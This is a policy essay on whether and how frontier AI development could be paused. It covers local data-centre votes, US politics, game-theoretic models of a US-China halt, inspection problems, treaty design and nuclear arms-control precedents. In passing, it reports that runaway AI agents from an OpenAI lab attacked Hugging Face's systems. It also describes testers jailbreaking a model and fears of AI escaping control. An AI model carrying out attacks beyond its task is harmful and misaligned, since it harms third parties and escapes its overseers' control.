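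These results are strong evidence that voters will not accept just anything for the sake of AI investment. The industry and its allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to a campaign group quoted in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), and still lost almost everywhere. Even if that ratio is exaggerated, spending clearly did not determine the outcome.

But few people who voted for the restrictions were voting to stop AI. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, heard repeatedly about utility bills and data centres. Researchers in Ohio heard the same worries about electricity bills in cities, suburbs and farming areas. Angela Huffman, who helped organize the opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, said she does not oppose AI in general, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*.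 She objected to tax breaks for developers and to how little say residents had.

A developer could meet many of these objections without slowing AI, by paying for its own power supply or building somewhere else. A national training pause, meanwhile, could leave electricity bills high, because running existing models for a growing number of customers also uses power.

The limits would not prevent frontier training either. An Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so a 25-megawatt site could hold roughly 17,000 of them. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they would reach the 10²⁵-operation threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill in about a week. Projects that already have approval may also keep it, since state law often protects existing permits. Residents therefore have the most power over a data centre while it is still being planned,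 which is consistent with Collingridge's argument.

Wider restrictions could have more effect. The group Conserve Ohio wants a 12-month moratorium on new data centres and hopes for a statewide vote in 2027 on a constitutional amendment with a 25-megawatt limit. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who won the governorship of Texas, has called for an immediate moratorium there. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at its Stargate site in Texas. A moratorium on new construction would leave Stargate running, but it could limit later, larger training runs if developers found no equally good site elsewhere.

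### What the midterms changed

By early December the Democrats had 260 of the 435 House seats and had taken nine Senate seats from the Republicans, according to Daily Kos' *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke* (2026). The Republicans previously held 53 Senate seats, so that gives the Democrats and their allies 56 of 100.

From January, Democrats will lead the committees and decide which bills get a hearing and a vote. A bill to pause AI could reach the floor of the House, which was very unlikely under Republican control. Democrats could also attach smaller measures to spending bills that the president needs.

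The Democrats can't pass a pause on their own. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. With every member voting, that means 290 votes in the House (30 more than the Democrats have) and 67 in the Senate (11 more).

AP found no consensus among Democrats either on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state laws. The leading proposals would set safety standards, require independent evaluation and make companies report incidents. Some Republicans have joined proposals to slow AI down. Nat Purser, whose institute wants mandatory audits for frontier developers, sees "real dealmaking potential" on regulation in the new Congress.

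Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, argues that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws, but Congress would have to pass the pause first.

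## Security framing and rivalry between states

Even if Congress passed a pause, opponents would object that China was still developing AI. The objection is powerful because officials in both countries discuss AI as a matter of national security, and a government that thinks its survival is at stake accepts policies it would otherwise reject.

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described a process they called securitization. Someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something people value, usually the state. If the audience accepts the claim, the government can take exceptional measures, such as acting in secret or giving orders without debate. The danger may be real or exaggerated. The three scholars studied what the declaration allows a government to do, and generally thought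 it better to handle problems through ordinary politics.

People use security arguments both for and against halting AI, depending on which danger they emphasize. President Trump's slogan "whoever wins AI, wins" presents a rival's victory as the danger, which makes a halt look like surrender. Campaigners who compare AI with nuclear war see racing to develop it as reckless because they consider the technology itself dangerous.

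Fear of a rival can also give a government the power to stop a model. The June order against Fable 5 was based on export controls, whereas a consumer-safety agency would probably have had to show its evidence first. The US also restricts the AI chips China can buy. On 16 November it tightened the rules on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These controls are binding, unlike the companies' voluntary pauses, but they restrict only one side.

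Emergency powers are a weak basis for a long halt. Officials can drop such measures as easily as they adopt them, as they did with the June order. A halt lasting years would need support that outlasts the sense of emergency.

### Washington and Beijing on slowing down

The Trump administration's main argument against slowing down is that China would catch up. Trump said in September that the US was leading and that he wanted to "keep it that way", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and said the best protection was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

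Trump accepts that AI has "some bad elements". But he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Afterwards he said that he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, both wanted moderate safety rules, but not rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

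Bessent leaves the decision to slow down to the companies, saying in *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* that "they can slow down anytime they want to." The companies are legally free to do so, but they hesitate to slow down alone, and the administration gives the same reason for not slowing the country down.

China's government dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that this and "malicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. He had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei's essay had described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger and the US was already restricting China's access to chips. A slowdown that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing much like those restrictions. Guo's criticism leaves open whether China would accept a halt that bound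 both countries equally.

The American and Chinese governments both want AI under control, but both also want to lead in it. Xi Jinping has said that AI should be "always under human control" and has called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems. China's latest five-year plan also calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators think further American controls will only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient.

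### When rivals race and when they can agree

Trump's slogan implies that winning is worth more than anything a country could gain by holding back. Game theorists test such claims by writing down what each side gets from each combination of choices. The table below uses illustrative numbers from *Agreements Have a Clock*, by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff.

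| | China halts | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US halts** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **US races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan gives each country 1 point for surviving and 4 points for controlling AI alone. If both halt or both race, each gets 2 points for shared control. A catastrophe would wipe out these points. Its probability is 10% if both halt, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 points and halting subtracts 0.2. A joint halt is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 points to each country, while racing alone is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

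Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing gives it 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other halts, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1.0 each, although they would each have got 2.5 if both had halted. AI companies face the same prisoner's dilemma at home.

Now suppose that one country racing alone is as dangerous as two, so that the risk is 40% in either case:

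| | China halts | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US halts** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.4, 2.2 |
| **US races** | 2.2, 0.4 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Each government now does best to halt if the other halts, but still does best to race if the other races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both governments want a joint halt, but each is afraid of halting alone. With these numbers, a government should halt only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. Inspections, or small first steps that each side can observe, could provide that confidence.

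If Gan's other numbers stay the same, the race becomes an assurance game when the risk from one country racing alone exceeds 34%. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% would keep the two countries in the game shown in the first table, while Christiano's 50% would move them to the one in the second. Neither man was estimating exactly this risk, but their numbers show how two well-informed people could disagree about whether an agreement is possible.

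The value of winning matters just as much. If sole control were worth less than 2 points instead of 4, each country would do better to halt, regardless of what the other did. A lead is worth a lot if it lets a country disarm its rival or stay ahead permanently, but much less if the rival can copy the technology within months. No available evidence settles how much a lead would be worth, so governments have to act on their beliefs. A president who thinks the danger is small and the prize enormous will believe the countries are in a race, even if the true payoffs would support an agreement.

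Fast detection can also remove the incentive to cheat. If a country that has halted discovers a secret programme early enough, it can start racing again. The cheat then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2, less than the 2.5 it would have got by complying. So monitoring can make an agreement possible even between governments that would both otherwise prefer to cheat.

### Why states resist inspection

Monitoring can create dangers of its own. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspectors need to see enough to know that a state is complying, but what they see may also help an enemy attack it. Sometimes no level of openness is both convincing and safe. They find this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the arms competition between the two world wars, and in the Cold War. A government may therefore refuse inspections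 even when it has nothing illegal to hide.

AI seems especially prone to this problem. An inspector who reads the code for a training run can check that it is legal, but may also learn how to build a better model. A data centre may serve hospitals and the army from the same racks. War on the Rocks (2026), a defence policy magazine, says that AI's many uses make cheating hard to detect and make states reluctant to disclose what their systems can do. Measuring power use or network traffic reveals less than reading code, but is weaker evidence of compliance. The code inspections in the MIRI draft would probably be among its hardest provisions to accept.

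### How long an agreement might hold

Gan uses the payoffs in the first table to ask how long two rivals could sustain a joint halt. The follower starts six months behind the leader. Following the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. MIRI guessed that China would need only about six.

Catching up can take longer than the original gap because the follower partly relies on copying, and there is less to copy as it gets closer. In a simplified version of the model, the time needed is

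T = ln(1 + u) ÷ d

Here d is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, both measured when the leader stops. For T to be twice the original gap, u must be about 3.9, so copying supplies about 80% of the follower's initial progress. This heavy reliance on copying follows from the 12-month figure, which is an assumption.

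During a joint halt, neither country's best model improves, but Gan assumes the stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips and needs less time to catch up. One that starts two years into the halt needs only 5.74 months, though a cap on chip production like MIRI's would lengthen that time. The less time a programme needs, the faster inspectors must discover it.

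Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%. The table below shows the average time to discovery that this implies.

| Months into the halt | Months the follower needs to catch up | Longest average time to discovery that deters cheating, in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 |

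Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, the best monitoring they are willing to pay for takes an average of 18 months to discover cheating. That is enough to deter cheating for the first 18.9 months of the planned three-year halt, after which the monitoring needed would cost more than the agreement is worth. Cooperation could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but the agreement could not start if monitoring cost twice as much.

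Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. If inspections also exposed secrets, as Coe and Vaynman warn, monitoring would be a greater burden, and the agreement would end sooner or never begin.

Gan says plainly that the payoffs and the cost of monitoring are chosen for illustration, and that the rest of the calibration describes a scenario. The dates are therefore not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. They also change a lot with the assumptions:

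- If computing power doubled every three months, cooperation would last only until month 10.9.
- If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and cooperation could not start at the original cost of monitoring.
- If both countries did the same safety research during the halt, and inspectors could verify it, cooperation might last until month 25.5.

The main example also leaves a lot of risk. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating not worthwhile, but a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Few leaders would stake national survival on those odds. To reduce a cheat's chance of success to 10% at the start of the halt, monitors would have to find a secret programme in about five months on average. On Gan's assumptions, the two countries would pay for that only if monitoring cost less than a third as much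 as in the main example.

Greater danger does not necessarily make an agreement easier to enforce. Gan repeats the calculation with a much higher chance, about 80%, that a race ends in catastrophe. A government that discovered cheating would then rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, and cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Even where cooperation can work, the model has a second stable outcome, in which both countries race because each expects the other to.

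*Agreements Have a Clock* also suggests that pacing by one country could increase the risk. In Gan's simulation, imposing a delay like Amodei's waiting period on the leader alone, while the follower races, raises the total chance of catastrophe from 80% to 87%. The delay slows the leader mainly at the end, when its models are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to reach the same stage. This result assumes that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other's programme. Without that assumption, the delay lowers the risk from 99% to 97%. The simulation is therefore a reason to be careful with one-sided pacing, but it doesn't show that Amodei's plan would backfire.

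### Deciding when the limits can end

Two governments that overcame these problems would still have to decide what the agreement was for and when to relax it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looks for guidance in earlier treaties on weapons and the environment. None includes conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose, though most set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. That suits a treaty meant to last indefinitely, but most supporters of an AI halt hope to resume development one day.

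Finke considers a limit on training compute that China and the members of NATO would sign and could raise in steps. For Finke, a good condition for raising the limit should, in order of importance, track the real danger, leave governments some freedom, be easy to verify and have worked before. The table gives the ratings for seven options.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Ease of verification | National freedom | Precedent |
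| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None written into the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member cites extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
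| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress on safety is rated the most accurate basis for relaxing a treaty's limits, but nobody knows how to define sufficient progress. Finke describes a developer that invited testers to trick its model into producing forbidden content. After 3,000 hours, no tester had succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have relaxed its limits too early.

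Governments may also disagree about what they are trying to prevent. One might fear AI systems that escape human control, while another worries more about terrorism or unemployment. They could agree to the same limit and later have no shared basis for deciding whether to keep or lift it.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The limits would start immediately and last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw earlier by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Members would need at least that long to respond if an outside country began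 building one.

This is a sensible way to begin while scientists still disagree, but it gives a reluctant member a lot of power. A government that wanted to resume racing could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the treaty to expire. Five years is also much longer than any of the periods in Gan's examples. A limit on training that let chips accumulate for that long could leave each side very little time to react to cheating.

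### The dialogue from Washington to Shenzhen

The US and China are still a long way from negotiating such terms. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls "a mismatch". That November, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, would make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, according to CNA's *Trump looms large over meeting between Biden and Xi*.

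Talks on AI resumed under Trump after his May 2026 summit with Xi in Beijing. On 20 September, Bessent negotiated for 12 hours with Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. They agreed to hold regular discussions and open an "incident line". Bessent also wanted the two sides to agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents or attacks by hackers. A common list would help with the problem Finke describes, because the governments could not agree that a danger had passed without first agreeing what it was.

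Trump and Xi approved the arrangement at their Washington summit that week. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's name for AI, and promised a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would have to report.

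Bessent described a somewhat broader agenda on 10 November. He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by Russian state media. The exchange could eventually help inspectors from both countries agree on what counts as a dangerous model, but it doesn't oblige either government to block one.

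Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This goes beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But the promise did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports a vaguer account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that they should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The two accounts are compatible, but only Bessent's mentions military decisions, and neither explains how anyone would check compliance.

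The two governments have announced no limits on the development of AI. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the US must stay ahead. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and then repeated his slogan in a new form, "whoever wins SI wins".

War on the Rocks classes the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidental conflict. Arms control would restrict what the two countries could build or use, and would usually include inspections and penalties. The dialogue and the incident channel have no restrictions, inspections or penalties. The Shenzhen understanding is closer to arms control because it would restrict how armies use AI, but it is a statement of intent, since it has no written text or inspections.

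A channel for warnings could still prevent a disaster. If runaway agents from an American laboratory attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for a deliberate strike. American officials could quickly call to explain what had happened and help both sides contain it. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, and President Obama used it in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. But such arrangements are easy to abandon. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under a European agreement.

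How much the dialogue would help with a future halt depends on whether the two countries are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, regular contact might gradually persuade each government that the other would also stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, better communication would not be enough, because each would still gain by cheating. Even building confidence takes staff and expertise. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' approval will produce "a channel rather than a process".

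## Nuclear weapons

Since 1946, governments have tried to prevent a nuclear arms race, end nuclear tests, stop more countries from getting the bomb and cap the largest arsenals. They have done much better at some of these goals than at others, so people on both sides of the AI debate can cite the nuclear record.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs and no other country had any. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, offered that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once international controls were working. An international authority would own or manage the most dangerous operations, including uranium mines and the plants that produce fissile material (the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb). It would license and inspect all other atomic work.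 A country that broke the rules would face punishment, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape it.

The officials and scientists who prepared the proposal doubted that inspectors alone would be enough. An enrichment plant can make fuel for reactors or for bombs, so a government that owned one could switch to making bomb fuel at any time. If an international body owned the plant, the government would have to seize it first, and other governments would notice.

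Moscow disliked the inspections and the loss of its veto, but the order of the steps was an even bigger problem. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and abandon its own bomb project early on, while the Americans kept their bombs until later. If the arrangement then broke down, only the Americans would know how to build a bomb. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which governments would ban the weapons, destroy existing ones within three months and work out controls afterwards. Washington refused to disarm before it could check on anyone else. The commission endorsed the American plan that December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further.

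The Baruch Plan might have failed even with better terms. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, quotes Gromyko's later judgment that Stalin would have insisted on his own bomb and "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". The American monopoly ended sooner than Washington expected. A 1949 US intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested their first one within months of the report.

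Talks on an AI halt would begin from a more equal position, since MIRI estimates that China is only about six months behind the United States and neither country has superintelligence. But the dispute over who moves first would probably return. The country that is behind has reason to demand that the leader give something up before inspectors arrive, while the leader has reason to demand inspections first.

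### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

The next serious attempt at restraint was to limit testing. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one man died. Scientists later found strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, in milk and in children's teeth. Then the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Ten months later, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

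The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how to check for them. Seismometers could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors. It asked for seven visits a year, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Tests in the open air were much easier to detect because their debris drifts across borders. The treaty therefore needed no inspectors, since it banned only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

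The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty worked well as a public health measure. Fallout dropped sharply, even though France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. But the treaty did little to slow weapons development. The Americans and Soviets moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. A treaty banning all tests followed in 1996. It has never entered into force, but only North Korea is known to have exploded a nuclear device this century.

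A ban on large AI training runs could have a similar side effect, because developers would put more effort into research that was still legal or hard to detect. Political support would also be harder to win. When leaders signed the 1963 test ban, fallout was already reaching voters' children, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the leaders themselves. The Hugging Face breach alarmed people in the industry but killed nobody.

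### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, was a bargain between unequal parties. Countries that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to help others get them and to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, though the treaty set no deadline. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology.

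Inspectors rely mainly on bookkeeping. A country declares its nuclear material, and the inspectors weigh it, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. For each site they then calculate

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The result should be zero, apart from measurement errors. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. In a plant that separates 8 tonnes a year, a 1% error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors can't rely on the accounts alone.

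The early system was weak. France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed outside it, and inspectors mostly saw only what governments chose to declare. In response to India's nuclear explosion in 1974, exporting countries drew up a list of equipment that they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered how much of its weapons programme Iraq had hidden, so the IAEA wrote an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and quicker access. The protocol is voluntary, and about 140 states have it in force, according to Asterisk.

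Robichaud finds this history encouraging because rules that look weak at first can grow stronger. But the nuclear rules took about three decades to do so, and several countries built bombs in the meantime.

### American and Soviet limits

The 1968 treaty didn't limit how many weapons the existing nuclear powers could have. The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their own forces in 1972, when they agreed to freeze the number of missile launchers. They chose launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines. Satellites couldn't count the warheads inside, and both countries fitted several warheads to each missile, so their arsenals kept growing even though they followed the agreement. Compute thresholds for AI have the same weakness, because they limit computing power, which officials can measure, rather than the capabilities officials fear.

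The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 introduced on-site inspections and eliminated a class of US and Soviet land-based missiles. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each posted inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for thirteen years. Later treaties limited warheads directly. The last, New START, took effect in 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

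New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year in total. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host could keep covered to hide their design. This partly answers the worry that inspections expose secrets. Nobody yet has an equally simple way to check an AI training run without seeing the code.

### Fewer countries, many more bombs

The effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons went much better than forecasters expected. President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. A secret study he had received a month earlier named eight countries that might acquire them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China and Israel did so by then, India and South Africa did so later, and the other four never did.

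The comparison with Kennedy's number makes the treaties look slightly more effective than they were. He was arguing for action, not making a neutral prediction, and governments acted partly because of warnings like his. But his warning was in line with other forecasts of the time. Robichaud cites a survey of forecasts from 1949 to 1964 in which the great majority called the spread of nuclear weapons inevitable.

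The countries that already had the bomb showed much less restraint. According to L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*, the world total passed 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and stood at 12,187 at the start of 2026. Arms treaties and the end of the Cold War made this 83% fall possible, but it started from a level that no military purpose could justify.

The decline in total warheads no longer means fewer usable weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that military stockpiles hold about 9,745 warheads, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. About 4,012 of these are deployed with missiles and aircraft. Warheads outside the stockpiles are retired and awaiting dismantlement.

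Keeping dangerous AI models away from new developers would resemble nuclear non-proliferation, which mostly worked. Halting frontier development would instead require the leading AI developers to restrain themselves, which the leading nuclear powers did only late and in part. The Baruch Plan, the closest nuclear precedent for such a halt, failed.

### Countries that gave up their programmes

Sweden worked on a bomb from 1945 and could probably have built one in the 1960s. Its military wanted the money for conventional weapons, much of the public objected, and its planners privately expected American help in a war with the Soviet Union. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and wound down the work without being forced to.

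South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. In 1989 it decided to dismantle its six bombs, as Cuban and South African forces withdrew from Angola and apartheid neared its end. IAEA inspectors later used the enrichment plant's records to estimate how much bomb-grade uranium the plant had made, and compared that with the uranium on hand. A similar check could not confirm that a developer had deleted every copy of an AI model, because copying a model uses up no material.

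Libya bought centrifuges for enriching uranium from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan. It gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, after years of sanctions and the interception of a ship carrying parts. Eight years later, rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons. Ukraine's experience also makes disarmament look unwise to some governments. In the 1990s it handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory, which it probably could not have launched without Moscow's codes, and received promises that others would respect its borders. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022.

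North Korea shows how a member can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It joined in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found that its plutonium samples did not match its declaration. The treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended it one day before it took effect, and froze its plutonium production under a deal with Washington. When that deal collapsed, North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was withdrawing and needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested a bomb in 2006. Finke's proposed AI treaty has a similar exit clause with four months' notice, and North Korea's example suggests that a member could do most of its preparation while still in the treaty.

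### The nuclear regime in late 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving American and Russian arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Its inspections had already stopped, first because of the pandemic in 2020 and then because Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Both countries said they were still observing the numerical limits.

The loss matters because each side has spare warheads in storage. In *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Knox (2026) estimates that the two countries could deploy hundreds more within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. Chips that pile up during an AI halt would create the same kind of danger.

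After New START expired, American and Russian officials agreed that new talks should begin quickly and agreed to reopen a channel between their armed forces, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, the podcast hosts Lewis and Stein (2026) mention a reported handshake deal to avoid anything drastic for six months, which would have run out in August if it existed.

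Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that there were still no negotiations by December. He blames Trump for letting New START lapse and turning down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to its limits. The administration says a treaty with Russia alone no longer makes sense. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official in charge of arms control, pointed to China's build-up and to Russia's shorter-range weapons, which New START did not cover. Russia wants to count British and French weapons as well.

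China will not join a nuclear arms limit until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. It has more than 600 warheads, while they have more than 5,000 each (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). A limit that suited the two leading countries became unacceptable to one of them once a third began to catch up. An AI agreement between the United States and China might face the same problem if another country or company began to catch up with them.

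The three presidents first discussed nuclear weapons as a group on 19 November in Shenzhen. Their declaration reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and the spread of nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that the declaration contained no timetable and no plan for arms control talks. Kimball points out that the three countries had signed a stronger statement with Britain and France in 2022. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), the three had been discussing limits on AI in nuclear arsenals before the summit. The declaration, as reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), doesn't mention AI.

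The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also under strain. A four-week review conference ended in May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The United States and Iran quarrelled throughout because American and Israeli air strikes on Iran had started a war in February. Iran was still refusing to let inspectors into nuclear sites that the US had bombed the year before, according to WTOP News' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). The talks failed even though negotiators had removed a direct call for a successor to New START from the draft, as reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

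The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force with 191 members, and no country has joined the nuclear powers since North Korea. The barrier to new nuclear states has weakened but still holds, although arms limits between the great powers have lapsed.

### Why so few countries built the bomb

There are five main explanations for the limited spread, and each fits some countries much better than others.

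| Explanation | Cases it fits | Cases it does not fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fissile material is hard to make | Libya and Iraq, which spent years trying | Japan and Germany, which could make it but have built no bomb |
| The superpowers applied pressure | South Korea and Taiwan, which stopped under American pressure | Israel, India and Pakistan |
| Allies offered protection | West Germany and Japan | Britain and France, which built bombs inside NATO |
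| A norm grew up against the bomb | Latin America, which declared itself a nuclear-free zone | North Korea |
| Most countries had little military need | South Africa after the war in Angola | South Korea and Taiwan, which faced serious threats |

Scarce material can explain only part of why so few countries have nuclear weapons, since about two dozen others have some of the technology and have stopped short of building one. But scarcity also makes a programme expensive and slow, which gives other governments time to discover it and respond. Their pressure and promises of protection would often have come too late without that delay.

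In Asterisk, Robichaud argues that the norm may matter most, since the system relies so much on what governments want. This is hard to test because countries with no interest in the bomb had the least reason to avoid the treaty, so its long membership list partly reflects decisions they would have made anyway. South Korea and Taiwan are more informative cases. Both had dangerous neighbours and active programmes in the 1970s, and both gave way when the United States, which protected them, objected. The most likely explanation is that most countries never badly wanted a bomb, and that pressure and protection settled many of the harder cases.

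If so, AI would be harder to restrain than nuclear weapons, because almost every government and large company wants better AI. Pressure could still work, because few countries make advanced chips. The closest equivalent to an alliance's protection might be guaranteed access to AI services for countries that agree not to train frontier models. Washington has already weakened any such offer with its June order against Fable 5.

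### Fissile material and chips

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) identifies an important similarity between nuclear weapons and frontier AI, which is that both depend on inputs few countries can produce. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and a frontier model requires advanced chips, so governments can restrict both technologies by controlling the supply of these inputs. Klyman and Piliero still think the differences matter more, including how easily an outsider can tell peaceful work from dangerous work.

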